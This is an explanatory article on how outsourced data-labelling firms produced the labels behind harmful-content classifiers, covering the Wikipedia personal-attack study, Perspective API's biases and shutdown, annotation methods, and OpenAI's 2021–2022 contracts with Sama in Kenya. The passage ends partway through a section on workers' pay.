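# Data-labelling companies and AI safety: how outsourced labels trained harmful-content classifiers and policy-following models

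## What data-labelling companies do and how a harmful-content classifier learns

A data-labelling vendor is a company that AI developers pay to have people sort, mark or write the examples from which a model learns. These workers are called annotators, or in some sources labellers or raters. Annotation means adding information to data before a model trains on it, and Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) lists labelling, tagging, transcribing and processing among its forms. Much of this work has nothing to do with safety, such as outlining pedestrians in photographs for driving software or judging whether a product matches a search.

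Some data-labelling work involves hate speech, threats, sexual material, self-harm and other content that a developer wants a system to recognise or avoid. Annotators read the text or look at the images and put each item in a category under the client's written rules. The client then uses the labels to train a harmful-content classifier, a model that scores how likely text or an image is to fall into a prohibited category.

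The rules usually consist of a taxonomy, which lists prohibited and permitted categories with grades of severity, and labelling instructions, which explain how to apply it, with examples and borderline cases. For example, a taxonomy might separate hateful text from merely rude text, and the instructions would then need to specify how to label a slur inside a quotation from a court judgment.

### From labels to scores

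A harmful-content classifier learns from examples instead of relying on a list of banned words. Such a list would flag news reports and support forums that use the words innocently, and it would miss clear threats that contain none of them.

Suppose a developer has several thousand messages, each with the label 1 for a threat or 0 for anything else. The training program converts each message into numbers, combines those numbers using a large set of adjustable weights, and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are close to noise. The program compares each score *s* with the label *y* and works out a penalty, most often

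$$-\left[\,y \ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\,\right]$$

so that a real threat with a score of 0.2 costs 1.61 and the same threat with a score of 0.9 costs only 0.11. It then shifts all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and goes round again, many times. Afterwards the developer tries the classifier on labelled messages that played no part in training. Many newer classifiers begin from a language model that has already trained on a great deal of general text, which cuts the number of labels they need.

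This procedure trains the classifier to match the labels, so it learns to detect harm only to the extent that the labels reflect it. If annotators consistently mark a minority group's joking use of a slur as hate, the classifier will give such jokes high scores. Those scores will count as correct when the classifier is tested on messages that the same annotators labelled.

The score does not measure severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled death threat. It also cannot always be read as a probability. Developers often train on data in which harmful items are far more common than in real traffic, and this makes the scores too high unless developers correct for it.

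Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, but it can lower recall and never raises it.

Rarity makes this trade much harsher than most people expect. Take 100,000 messages of which 1 in 1,000, so 100 in all, is harmful, and an invented classifier at two thresholds:

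| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 99,900 | 999 | 50 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 90 of 1,089, about 8% | 70 of 120, about 58% |

At the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but eleven out of every twelve flags are mistakes. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the classifier gets 99.0% of the messages right at that threshold, while a program that called every message harmless would get 99.9%. Researchers who work on rare categories therefore often report the AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. It runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing on these messages would score about 0.001.

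Published error figures need the same care. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a leaked Facebook document according to which algorithms wrongly treated nonviolent Arabic content as terrorist content 77% of the time. This may mean that 77% of the removals were wrong, since Facebook can hardly have taken down three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. In that case, the precision was 23%, which is bad but unsurprising for a rare category, given the arithmetic above. The figure doesn't measure recall.

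If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, annotators reading at random would have to read about a million to find a thousand harmful ones, so clients tend to select likely candidates beforehand. This saves a great deal of money, but it also means that the material annotators read can contain a far higher proportion of harmful messages than the website it came from.

### What the client builds with the labels

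A developer can put the same labour to three quite different uses.

One use of the classifier is to filter training data. Before training a large model, the developer runs the classifier over the collected text or images and removes whatever scores above the threshold. Wrongly removing one document matters little, but if the mistakes cluster, say in medical writing or in one community's dialect, the training data will contain less of that material, and nobody may notice for a long time.

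A detector on a live system scores posts, requests to a chatbot or the chatbot's answers as they arrive, and the operator may block the item, show a warning or pass it to a human reviewer. Each false alarm affects a particular user, which is a reason to care more about precision here.

Developers can also use the labels to train the chat model itself to follow the policy and refuse prohibited requests, without a separate classifier. Annotators then mostly judge or write model answers, instead of sorting other people's posts as they would for a detector. Much of their work produces preference data, which shows which of two answers a person judged better.

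A developer may well use all three at once. A claim that annotators "made a chatbot safer" could refer to any of them, and each requires different evidence. A good AUPRC shows that a detector can rank messages well, but not that anyone used the detector to filter a training set, let alone that a chat model behaves differently.

### The vendors

The oldest of the large suppliers were open crowd platforms. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. Clients posted small tasks, each for a fee that could be as low as one cent, and workers who had signed up online chose among them. Clients could require workers to pass a test first, and could accept or reject the work they submitted. CrowdFlower, which began in 2007 as Dolores Labs, sold access to crowd labour along with software for checking the work. One of its checks was to mix in test questions with known answers to catch careless annotators.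 The company later renamed itself Figure Eight, and the data company Appen bought it for $300 million in 2019.

Crowds suit short questions that need little training. Crowd workers can be hired quickly but leave just as quickly, so a client cannot easily build up a group that knows a forty-page policy. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, the original crowd platform, on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser, attributed the platform's decline to years of low investment while rivals drew workers away, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

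Sama used a different model, a managed workforce in an office. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as Samasource, a non-profit meant to bring digital work to poor regions, and it became a for-profit business in 2019. Its main centres were in Kenya and Uganda, where it trained people for some weeks and then had them work on site. A client of such a firm can send long instructions, answer questions and change the rules partway through, and the same people will still be working on the project. OpenAI turned to Sama in 2021 to label harmful text. Sama is closing too; TIME (2026) reported in November that the company had told creditors it was winding down and liquidating.

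Companies in the third group either grew alongside language models or reorganised their business around them. Scale AI started in 2016 by labelling images for self-driving cars, and Surge AI was founded in 2020. Both recruit workers online, much as the crowd platforms did, but they screen them for particular skills and sell clients a managed service. Surge AI's sales page, *Data Labeling for Content Moderation*, advertises labels for toxicity, hate speech, spam, misinformation, sexual material and "adversarial training". Both firms also supply work on chat models' answers.

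Expert writing can pay far more than other labelling work. Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student who signed up to write hard reasoning questions for ChatGPT, told Stanford HAI that he received $100 an hour and had read of contractors elsewhere earning $1 to $2. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with a pay gap between expert writing and sorting toxic material.

Ties between these firms and their clients can change within weeks. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, and days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun winding down that work before the deal, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. A year later, Scale AI had a new chief executive and was turning towards enterprise customers, as Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis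 deSouza as CEO*.

### Who decides what

Normally the client writes the taxonomy and the instructions, supplies the items to be labelled and sets the quality it will accept, and the vendor recruits annotators, trains them on the instructions, passes their questions to the client and pays them. The vendor also checks their work using test questions, second readings by senior staff, and measures of annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label, corrected for chance.

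Few studies have observed this arrangement directly, but their findings agree. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on fieldwork at two annotation companies, found that annotation followed the client's requirements in every project observed. Annotators and their managers generally assumed that the client knew how the data ought to look because the client knew the product. Several said that clear instructions and fewer categories made the job easier. The vendors competed on price, so they aimed for speed and uniform labels. These were computer-vision projects, so applying the finding to harmful content is an inference. It seems a safe one, because a client has more to lose from defining hate speech loosely than from defining a kerb loosely.

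The client writes the taxonomy and the vendor's annotators apply it, so either company can cause a classifier to go wrong. If the taxonomy forbids something harmless, the client is at fault, because even annotators who apply it perfectly will produce a bad classifier. The vendor is at fault when tired or badly trained annotators misapply a sound taxonomy, although the client may have set the price and the deadline.

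Some clients and vendors divide the work differently. On an open crowd platform, the client does most of the vendor's job itself, including the training and the checks. Some vendors may also sell help with writing the policy. An unnamed executive quoted on Surge AI's sales page credits the firm with help in "designing our tasks and guidelines", which suggests this, although such a testimonial is weak evidence.

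### Annotators and content moderators

A content moderator decides whether live posts on a platform stay up, while an annotator labels examples, with no immediate effect on anyone's post. The two jobs are often confused in reports, and they can involve the same material, building and employer. A platform may also later use its moderators' decisions as training labels.

Data labelling is confused with content moderation mainly because Sama did both. According to the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish, the firm began labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also Meta's moderation hub for Africa. Sama gave up moderation in 2023, after lawsuits and allegations of psychological harm and union busting, but kept its annotation business. The case that 184 former moderators brought in Kenya therefore concerns Facebook posts. It isn't evidence about the text that Sama's annotators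 labelled for OpenAI, though it may be evidence about how Sama treated its workers. Du and Okolo also treat "data laborers" as one group, although the Kenyan and Ghanaian lawsuits they describe were brought by moderators.

### What kind of record exists

Most contracts between developers and vendors, and most labelling instructions, are confidential. In Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026), Cunyan Ma, a student who built a public map of data workers and the firms that use them, says that most knowledge of the field comes "from anecdotal reports from authors and journalists". The rest has to come from research papers, leaked documents, court filings and the workers themselves, and each is useful for different questions.

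Developers' research papers are the best source on method. They can give category definitions, numbers of examples and test scores, but they often include little about who did the labelling and on what terms. Outside researchers sometimes fill part of this gap. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), for example, combined interviews with annotators, industry managers and the engineers who order the data.

Court filings can give precise details about hours and unpaid training, but they are one party's allegations until a court rules, and nobody in an employment dispute has a reason to explain how a classifier works. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) describes a class action accusing Surge AI of misclassifying annotators as independent contractors, and similar allegations the same law firm made about Scale AI in 2024. The Oxford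 Economics report in that headline is slanted in the companies' favour, since Scale AI commissioned it.

Data workers' testimony is much better evidence about their working conditions than about what happened to their labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, uses US data workers' accounts to describe unclear evaluation, time pressure and inadequate training. Du and Okolo note that workers often do not know which system they are helping to build, and that Kenyan labellers on the Remotasks platform did not know that Scale AI owned it.

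Speaking out can also be risky. In 2026 Sama annotators told Swedish journalists that they had viewed intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. The timing does not prove that Meta ended the contract because of the interviews, but other annotators who are considering speaking out will have noticed it.

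## Crowd workers' opinions as training labels: the first toxicity classifiers

The labels behind the best-known toxicity classifier described comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteer editors discuss articles and sometimes insult one another. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) set out to measure how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments posted there between 2004 and 2015. That was too many to read, so they paid crowd workers on CrowdFlower to label a small part and trained a classifier on those labels to score the rest. Ellery Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the other two worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that turned the method into a public service called Perspective API. The three released the labels and the classifier, so outsiders can follow each step, which is rarely possible with vendor work.

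### Collecting the votes

The researchers began with a random sample of 37,611 comments. Annotators judged only 0.9% of these, about 340, to be attacks, which is very few to train on. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Annotators judged 16.9% of these, about 13,200, to be attacks. The combined set had 115,737 comments, 11.7% of them attacks. Collecting as many attacks by random sampling alone would have required about 1.5 million comments and, at ten votes per comment, 15 million judgements instead of 1.2 million.

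Comments by blocked users show the kinds of attack that moderators notice and punish, so this shortcut probably gave the classifier fewer examples of hostility that usually goes unpunished.

Each annotator answered "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and could tick whether the attack was aimed at the recipient, aimed at someone else, or only quoted. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They did not use these distinctions, so a comment that merely reported someone else's insult seems to have counted as an attack.

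Before starting, annotators took a test of ten questions with known answers and needed 70% to pass. The test excluded only about the worst 2%. A person guessing at random between "attack" and "not an attack" would pass about 17% of the time, which is one reason to keep checking annotators after the test. CrowdFlower mixed further test questions into the real work at a rate of 10%. At least ten people labelled each comment. The researchers then threw out votes from anyone who had marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack.

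### How far the annotators agreed

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, since two people who almost always say "not an attack" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two annotators disagree about the same comment, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the votes at random among the comments. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

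The Wikipedia votes had an alpha of 0.45. Suppose that 11.7% of individual votes were for "attack", the same as the share of comments with a majority for it. Two votes drawn at random from all comments would then differ 20.7% of the time (2 × 0.117 × 0.883). An alpha of 0.45 implies that two votes on the same comment differed about 11.4% of the time. Two annotators therefore agreed on roughly 89% of comments, compared with the 79% expected by chance.

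Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.8. By that standard 0.45 is poor, though Wulczyn and colleagues note that it is similar to results from other crowdsourced studies of online abuse. Alpha cannot show whether people disagreed because they were careless or because they had different ideas of what counts as an attack.

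### Keeping the minority's votes

The usual way to turn ten annotators' votes into one training label is to take the majority. If seven call a comment an attack, the label becomes [0, 1], where the first number stands for "not an attack" and the second for "attack". Wulczyn and colleagues also tried keeping the proportions, [0.3, 0.7], which researchers now usually call a soft label.

The penalty formula given earlier, called the cross-entropy, works with both kinds of label. If the classifier gives the comment an attack score of $s$, the penalty is $-\ln s$ with the majority label and $-0.3\ln(1-s) - 0.7\ln s$ with the soft label.

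| Attack score | Penalty with [0, 1] | Penalty with [0.3, 0.7] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

With the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the score rises, so training pushes the score towards 1. With the soft label, the penalty is lowest at exactly 0.7, and a score of 0.95 gets a higher penalty than a score of 0.5. A comment that all ten annotators call an attack gets [0, 1] under either method. The majority method therefore gives a six-to-four split the same label as a unanimous vote, while soft labels distinguish the two. The soft penalty is also the average of the penalties for the ten separate votes, so the classifier in effect learns to predict how a panel would split.

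The researchers tested this on simple classifiers that looked at short runs of words or characters. The character versions did better, probably because people misspell insults. For the character-based neural network, soft labels raised the AUC from 95.90 to 96.59. The AUC, a different measure from the AUPRC, is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Wrong orderings therefore fell by about a sixth, from 4.10 to 3.41 in 100. The Spearman correlation rose from 58.77 to 68.17. It measures how closely the ranking of comments by score matches their ranking by share of votes, with 100 being a perfect match.

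The Spearman gain is unsurprising, because majority labels leave out the share of workers who called each comment an attack. The AUC gain is more interesting, because AUC measured only how well a classifier separated the comments the majority called attacks from the rest, and the classifier trained on dissenting votes as well still did better. AUC rose in all four pairs of classifiers, though in one pair only from 96.18 to 96.24. The researchers also used the same comments to tune the classifiers and to compare them, so the size of the improvement is unreliable.

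### As good as three workers

*Ex Machina* is often remembered for the claim that its classifier was as good as three crowd workers. To test this, the researchers had 8,000 comments labelled 20 times each. For every comment, they set aside ten random votes as the truth, averaged a few of the remaining votes, and checked how well that average predicted the ten. They then ran the same check on their best logistic regression classifier.

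| Predictor | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 annotators | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 annotators | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 annotators | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier beat three pooled annotators on both measures. On AUC it matched five, so the claim is, if anything, modest by the study's own numbers. But the comparison probably favors the classifier slightly, because three yes-or-no votes can only average to four different values, which leaves thousands of ties, whereas the classifier gives nearly every comment its own score.

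A bigger reservation is that the test measures how well the classifier predicts other crowd workers' judgments. The researchers acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, who might not understand a personal attack the way Wikipedia's own community does.

A classifier "as good as three workers" can still be unreliable on any single comment. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.425, at which precision and recall were both 0.63. More than a third of the flagged comments were not attacks according to the annotators, and the classifier missed more than a third of the attacks the annotators had identified. Because these errors cancelled out, the total number of attacks was about right, which was what the researchers needed. They could estimate, for example, that fewer than a fifth of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. Using the same threshold to punish users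 automatically would be much less safe.

### Perspective API

In 2017, Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that websites can use to score the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) write in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* that Jigsaw trained the first model on the 100,000 or so comments with ten votes each, and later retrained it on more data. The public datasets Jigsaw lists include about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that some 5,000 crowd workers rated for toxicity, and about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a platform that shut down in 2017.

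The question put to annotators had changed from personal attacks to toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. This definition covers far more than personal attacks, and it requires annotators to predict how other people will behave. It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away, since Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper trees of replies. Some readers may well leave while others join in, but then the effect depends on the reader as much as on the text.

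At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their language models' output and to reduce harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). Vasserman had a product to promote, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* also cites published work in which Google and DeepMind describe filtering training text with Perspective. OpenAI later compared its own moderation classifier with Perspective.

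To test Perspective outside Wikipedia, Saveski and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 3,000 random tweets, three workers to each, using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The workers agreed even less than the Wikipedia annotators had, with an alpha of 0.32. At the best threshold, Perspective reached an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.63 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are). The F1 rose to 0.73 on tweets where all three workers agreed, so part of what looks like classifier error is disagreement among the workers.

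The scores are easy to misread. In *Ex Machina*, a score of 0.7 from a classifier with soft labels was a prediction that 70% of annotators would see an attack. Perspective's published scores do not mean this, because Jigsaw normalised them to a collection in which half the comments are toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 accurately meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such a collection, the chance on a site where 1% of comments are toxic would be about 8%, because the odds would be 9 to 99 instead of 9 to 1.

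### Identity words and dialect

Jigsaw's own researchers found early on that their classifier gave some harmless sentences toxicity scores that were too high. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, on the website of the conference organiser Data Council, show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim".

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the bias to the mix of training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, then some 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not on such data. This can happen even if every annotator labelled correctly, because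 people on the talk pages used the word mostly as an insult and the training set had too few ordinary uses for a classifier to learn the difference.

Their remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 labelled comments, choosing passages that contained the affected words and matching them by length. They then generated 77,000 short test sentences by slotting identity terms into fixed templates, and compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate:

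$$\sum_{t} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72. The total for one classifier could not exceed 51, the number of terms, so the published figures presumably add up the ten classifiers trained in each condition. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The fix clearly helped, but much of the gap remained, and the method works only for words someone thought to list.

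Dialect is a harder problem because the workers' votes themselves may be wrong. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two large sets of tweets labelled by workers on Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower). They used word patterns to estimate which tweets were in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

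Classifiers trained on these labels exaggerated the pattern. The first marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as "abusive". These were errors even by the annotators' own standard, because the annotators had labelled the same tweets inoffensive.

The 46.3% figure can't be assumed to hold for Perspective. The first dataset was collected by searching for hate-speech vocabulary, and 77% of its tweets were labelled "offensive", so any classifier trained on it will be too quick to label tweets offensive. But Perspective made the same type of mistake when it gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in the dialect, a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

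In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some Mechanical Turk workers what dialect a tweet was probably in, and asked others to think about the author's likely race. Without either hint, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect hint and 30.1% with the race hint. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Still, a few lines of instruction reduced the "yes" answers by about a quarter, which suggests that the original labels depended a good deal on what the instructions left out.

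### Annotators' attitudes

Two years later, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured annotators' beliefs directly by having 641 people rate the same 15 posts and then fill in psychological questionnaires, including a standard scale of racist beliefs. People who scored higher on that scale tended to rate posts hostile to Black people as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which is strong for attitude research and corresponds to about a third of the variation between raters.

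The evidence that annotators' beliefs shape their labels is solid for openly hostile posts but fairly thin for posts in African American English. The correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and calling the dialect posts racist was only 0.09, and white and Black annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found these posts. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative raters found the dialect posts somewhat more offensive.

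The researchers also checked whose ratings Perspective's scores matched. On posts hostile to Black people, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the other annotators. This is weak evidence that Perspective learned racist opinions, although people have cited it as proof. The p-value was 0.056, both correlations are low, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot.

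Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, too few to settle such questions. Suppose 40% of people would find a message unsafe. A randomly chosen panel of five would have an "unsafe" majority about 32% of the time, while a panel of 101 would have one about 2% of the time. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore collected far more ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A group of 123 Americans, roughly balanced by age and ethnicity, each rated 350 of the conversations. Another 990 conversations each got 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

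Adding more raters did not eliminate disagreement. After removing 19 careless raters from the 350-conversation set, the researchers found that about 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure", and that some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others did. They admit that they cannot fully separate sincere differences from mistakes.

They also had in-house safety experts label the same 350 conversations. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult conversations, so the gap would be smaller in everyday traffic. But a company that trained a filter on the crowd's majority would let through a lot of material that its own policy staff wanted to stop. *SimBench* (2025) later included the 990 conversations in a test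 of whether language models can reproduce the spread of human answers.

### Recording opinions or enforcing a rulebook

Much of this trouble comes from never deciding what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two aims in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In descriptive labelling, as in an opinion survey, annotators report what they personally think, and the spread of answers is the result. In prescriptive labelling, they are asked to set their own views aside and apply written rules.

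An experiment with 60 annotators and 200 tweets showed the difference between asking for opinions and asking annotators to apply criteria. One group of 20 answered whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. A second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether the tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition instead of the guidelines.

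| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha. The third row is the most useful for anyone who commissions labels, because it shows that a one-line definition produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. A client who sends a vendor only a definition is therefore paying for labellers' opinions.

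The case for recording opinions is that contested questions have no correct answer. A survey shows which posts divide people and which groups object to them, and it keeps minority views that a majority vote would discard. Developers can use the results to estimate how many users would object to a decision. But a sound survey needs dozens or hundreds of people per item, drawn from the right population, and it is hard to distinguish an unusual belief from a careless click.

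Rulebooks suit organisations that have to act consistently. A platform or chatbot developer needs to treat the same request the same way every time, and if it has published a policy, it needs a classifier that follows it. Disagreement between annotators also becomes useful, because it means that someone has misread the rules or that the rules have a gap, and the client can fix either problem. If the client publishes the rulebook, outsiders can read it and object to it. The danger is that people mistake consistency for correctness, since a bad rule about dialect could produce a kappa of 0.78 just as easily as a good one.

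Röttger and colleagues criticise only datasets that commit neither to a single right answer nor to recording disagreement, which in their view includes most of the field. *Ex Machina* mixes the two approaches. Its entry test treated questions about personal attacks as having right answers, while its soft labels preserved split votes. This was reasonable for estimating how often attacks happen on Wikipedia, but less sound as the basis for a service that thousands of others would treat as a measure of toxicity in general.

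The argument for a rulebook seems decisive when a developer has its own policy to enforce, because a chatbot's users are subject to that policy rather than to a crowd's average opinion. Surveys are still useful for deciding what the policy should be.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool as the reasons. Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in moving to another tool.

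The loss of Perspective will affect researchers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of the 223 that were not critiques, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions. Retraining was sensible because slang changes, but nobody outside the company could tell which version had produced a given score. One damaging example concerns RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test how readily a language model produces toxic continuations. When another team rescored the collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also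 changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. A model could therefore appear safer in a later paper even though its developer hadn't changed it.

Hartmann and colleagues also describe a circular check, in which a developer uses Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished model. The filter removes too much harmless African American English, so the model rarely writes in the dialect, and Perspective then scores the effect of this mistake as an improvement.

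Perspective's flaws don't undermine every study that relied on it. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, applied it to more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions without adjusting it to their data. But they used it to check their own hate-speech classifier, and the two sets of scores rose and fell together over four years. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, which would invalidate a comparison between countries but matters much less for a trend within one country.

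The critique is a position paper, and the set of openly governed, versioned classifiers it proposes as a replacement does not exist yet. It also concedes that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published its data and its own bias tests, while closed competitors have escaped the same scrutiny. The critique's archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets at least lets others check old results.

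The crowd workers' labels will still be in use after the service closes, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the datasets that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's intent.

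## OpenAI's contracts with Sama, 2021 to 2022

In late 2021 OpenAI needed text labelled according to its own rules about harmful content, rather than a crowd's average opinion of rudeness. It hired Sama, whose staff in Nairobi read passages and sorted them into OpenAI's categories.

Most of what outsiders know about this project comes from Billy Perrigo's investigation for TIME magazine, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). It drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four anonymous Sama employees who feared for their livelihoods. Perrigo told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, 2023) that he learned OpenAI was a client after publishing an earlier story on Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Four former workers, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu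 and Bill Mulinya, later spoke under their own names. The evidence is much better on money and staffing than on the labelling instructions or what OpenAI did with the labels.

### What the labels were for

GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist output, because its training text included hundreds of billions of words from the internet. People could not have cleaned that text by hand. Three hundred people reading 240 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need almost 40 years to read 300 billion words.

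OpenAI therefore wanted a classifier. It confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which was eventually built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic material from training data. Those are two of the three uses of labels described earlier. OpenAI did not say that Sama contributed to the third, training the chat model itself to refuse. The workers described sorting passages into categories, which is how one trains a detector. TheWrap nevertheless presented the project as an example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its behaviour.

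ChatGPT did not exist yet, and the workers did not know what they were helping to build. According to *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast by Annie Minoff and Karen Hao, they also did not know at first that OpenAI was the client or where the passages came from.

### Three contracts and three teams

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. The Wall Street Journal reported about 50 workers, which may include people who joined late or left early. Some of the workers had previously done much milder work. Mathenge, who led a team, had labelled laser scans of streets for self-driving cars.

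OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, starting in November 2021. The Wall Street Journal, citing an OpenAI research paper, reported that some came from the internet and that language models had generated others. Junior workers, whom Sama called agents, labelled the passages, and quality analysts such as Okinyi checked the labels.

Mathenge told TheWrap that the options for sexual text included child sexual abuse, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content. These closely match the four grades of sexual content in the taxonomy that OpenAI later published in its main paper on moderation, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper mentions only "external annotators", not Sama, but the match makes it likely that Sama's teams worked from an early version of the same taxonomy.

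### Who got what from $12.50 an hour

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, plus about $70 a month for handling explicit material and commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that agents took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 if they met every target, and that quality analysts could reach $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

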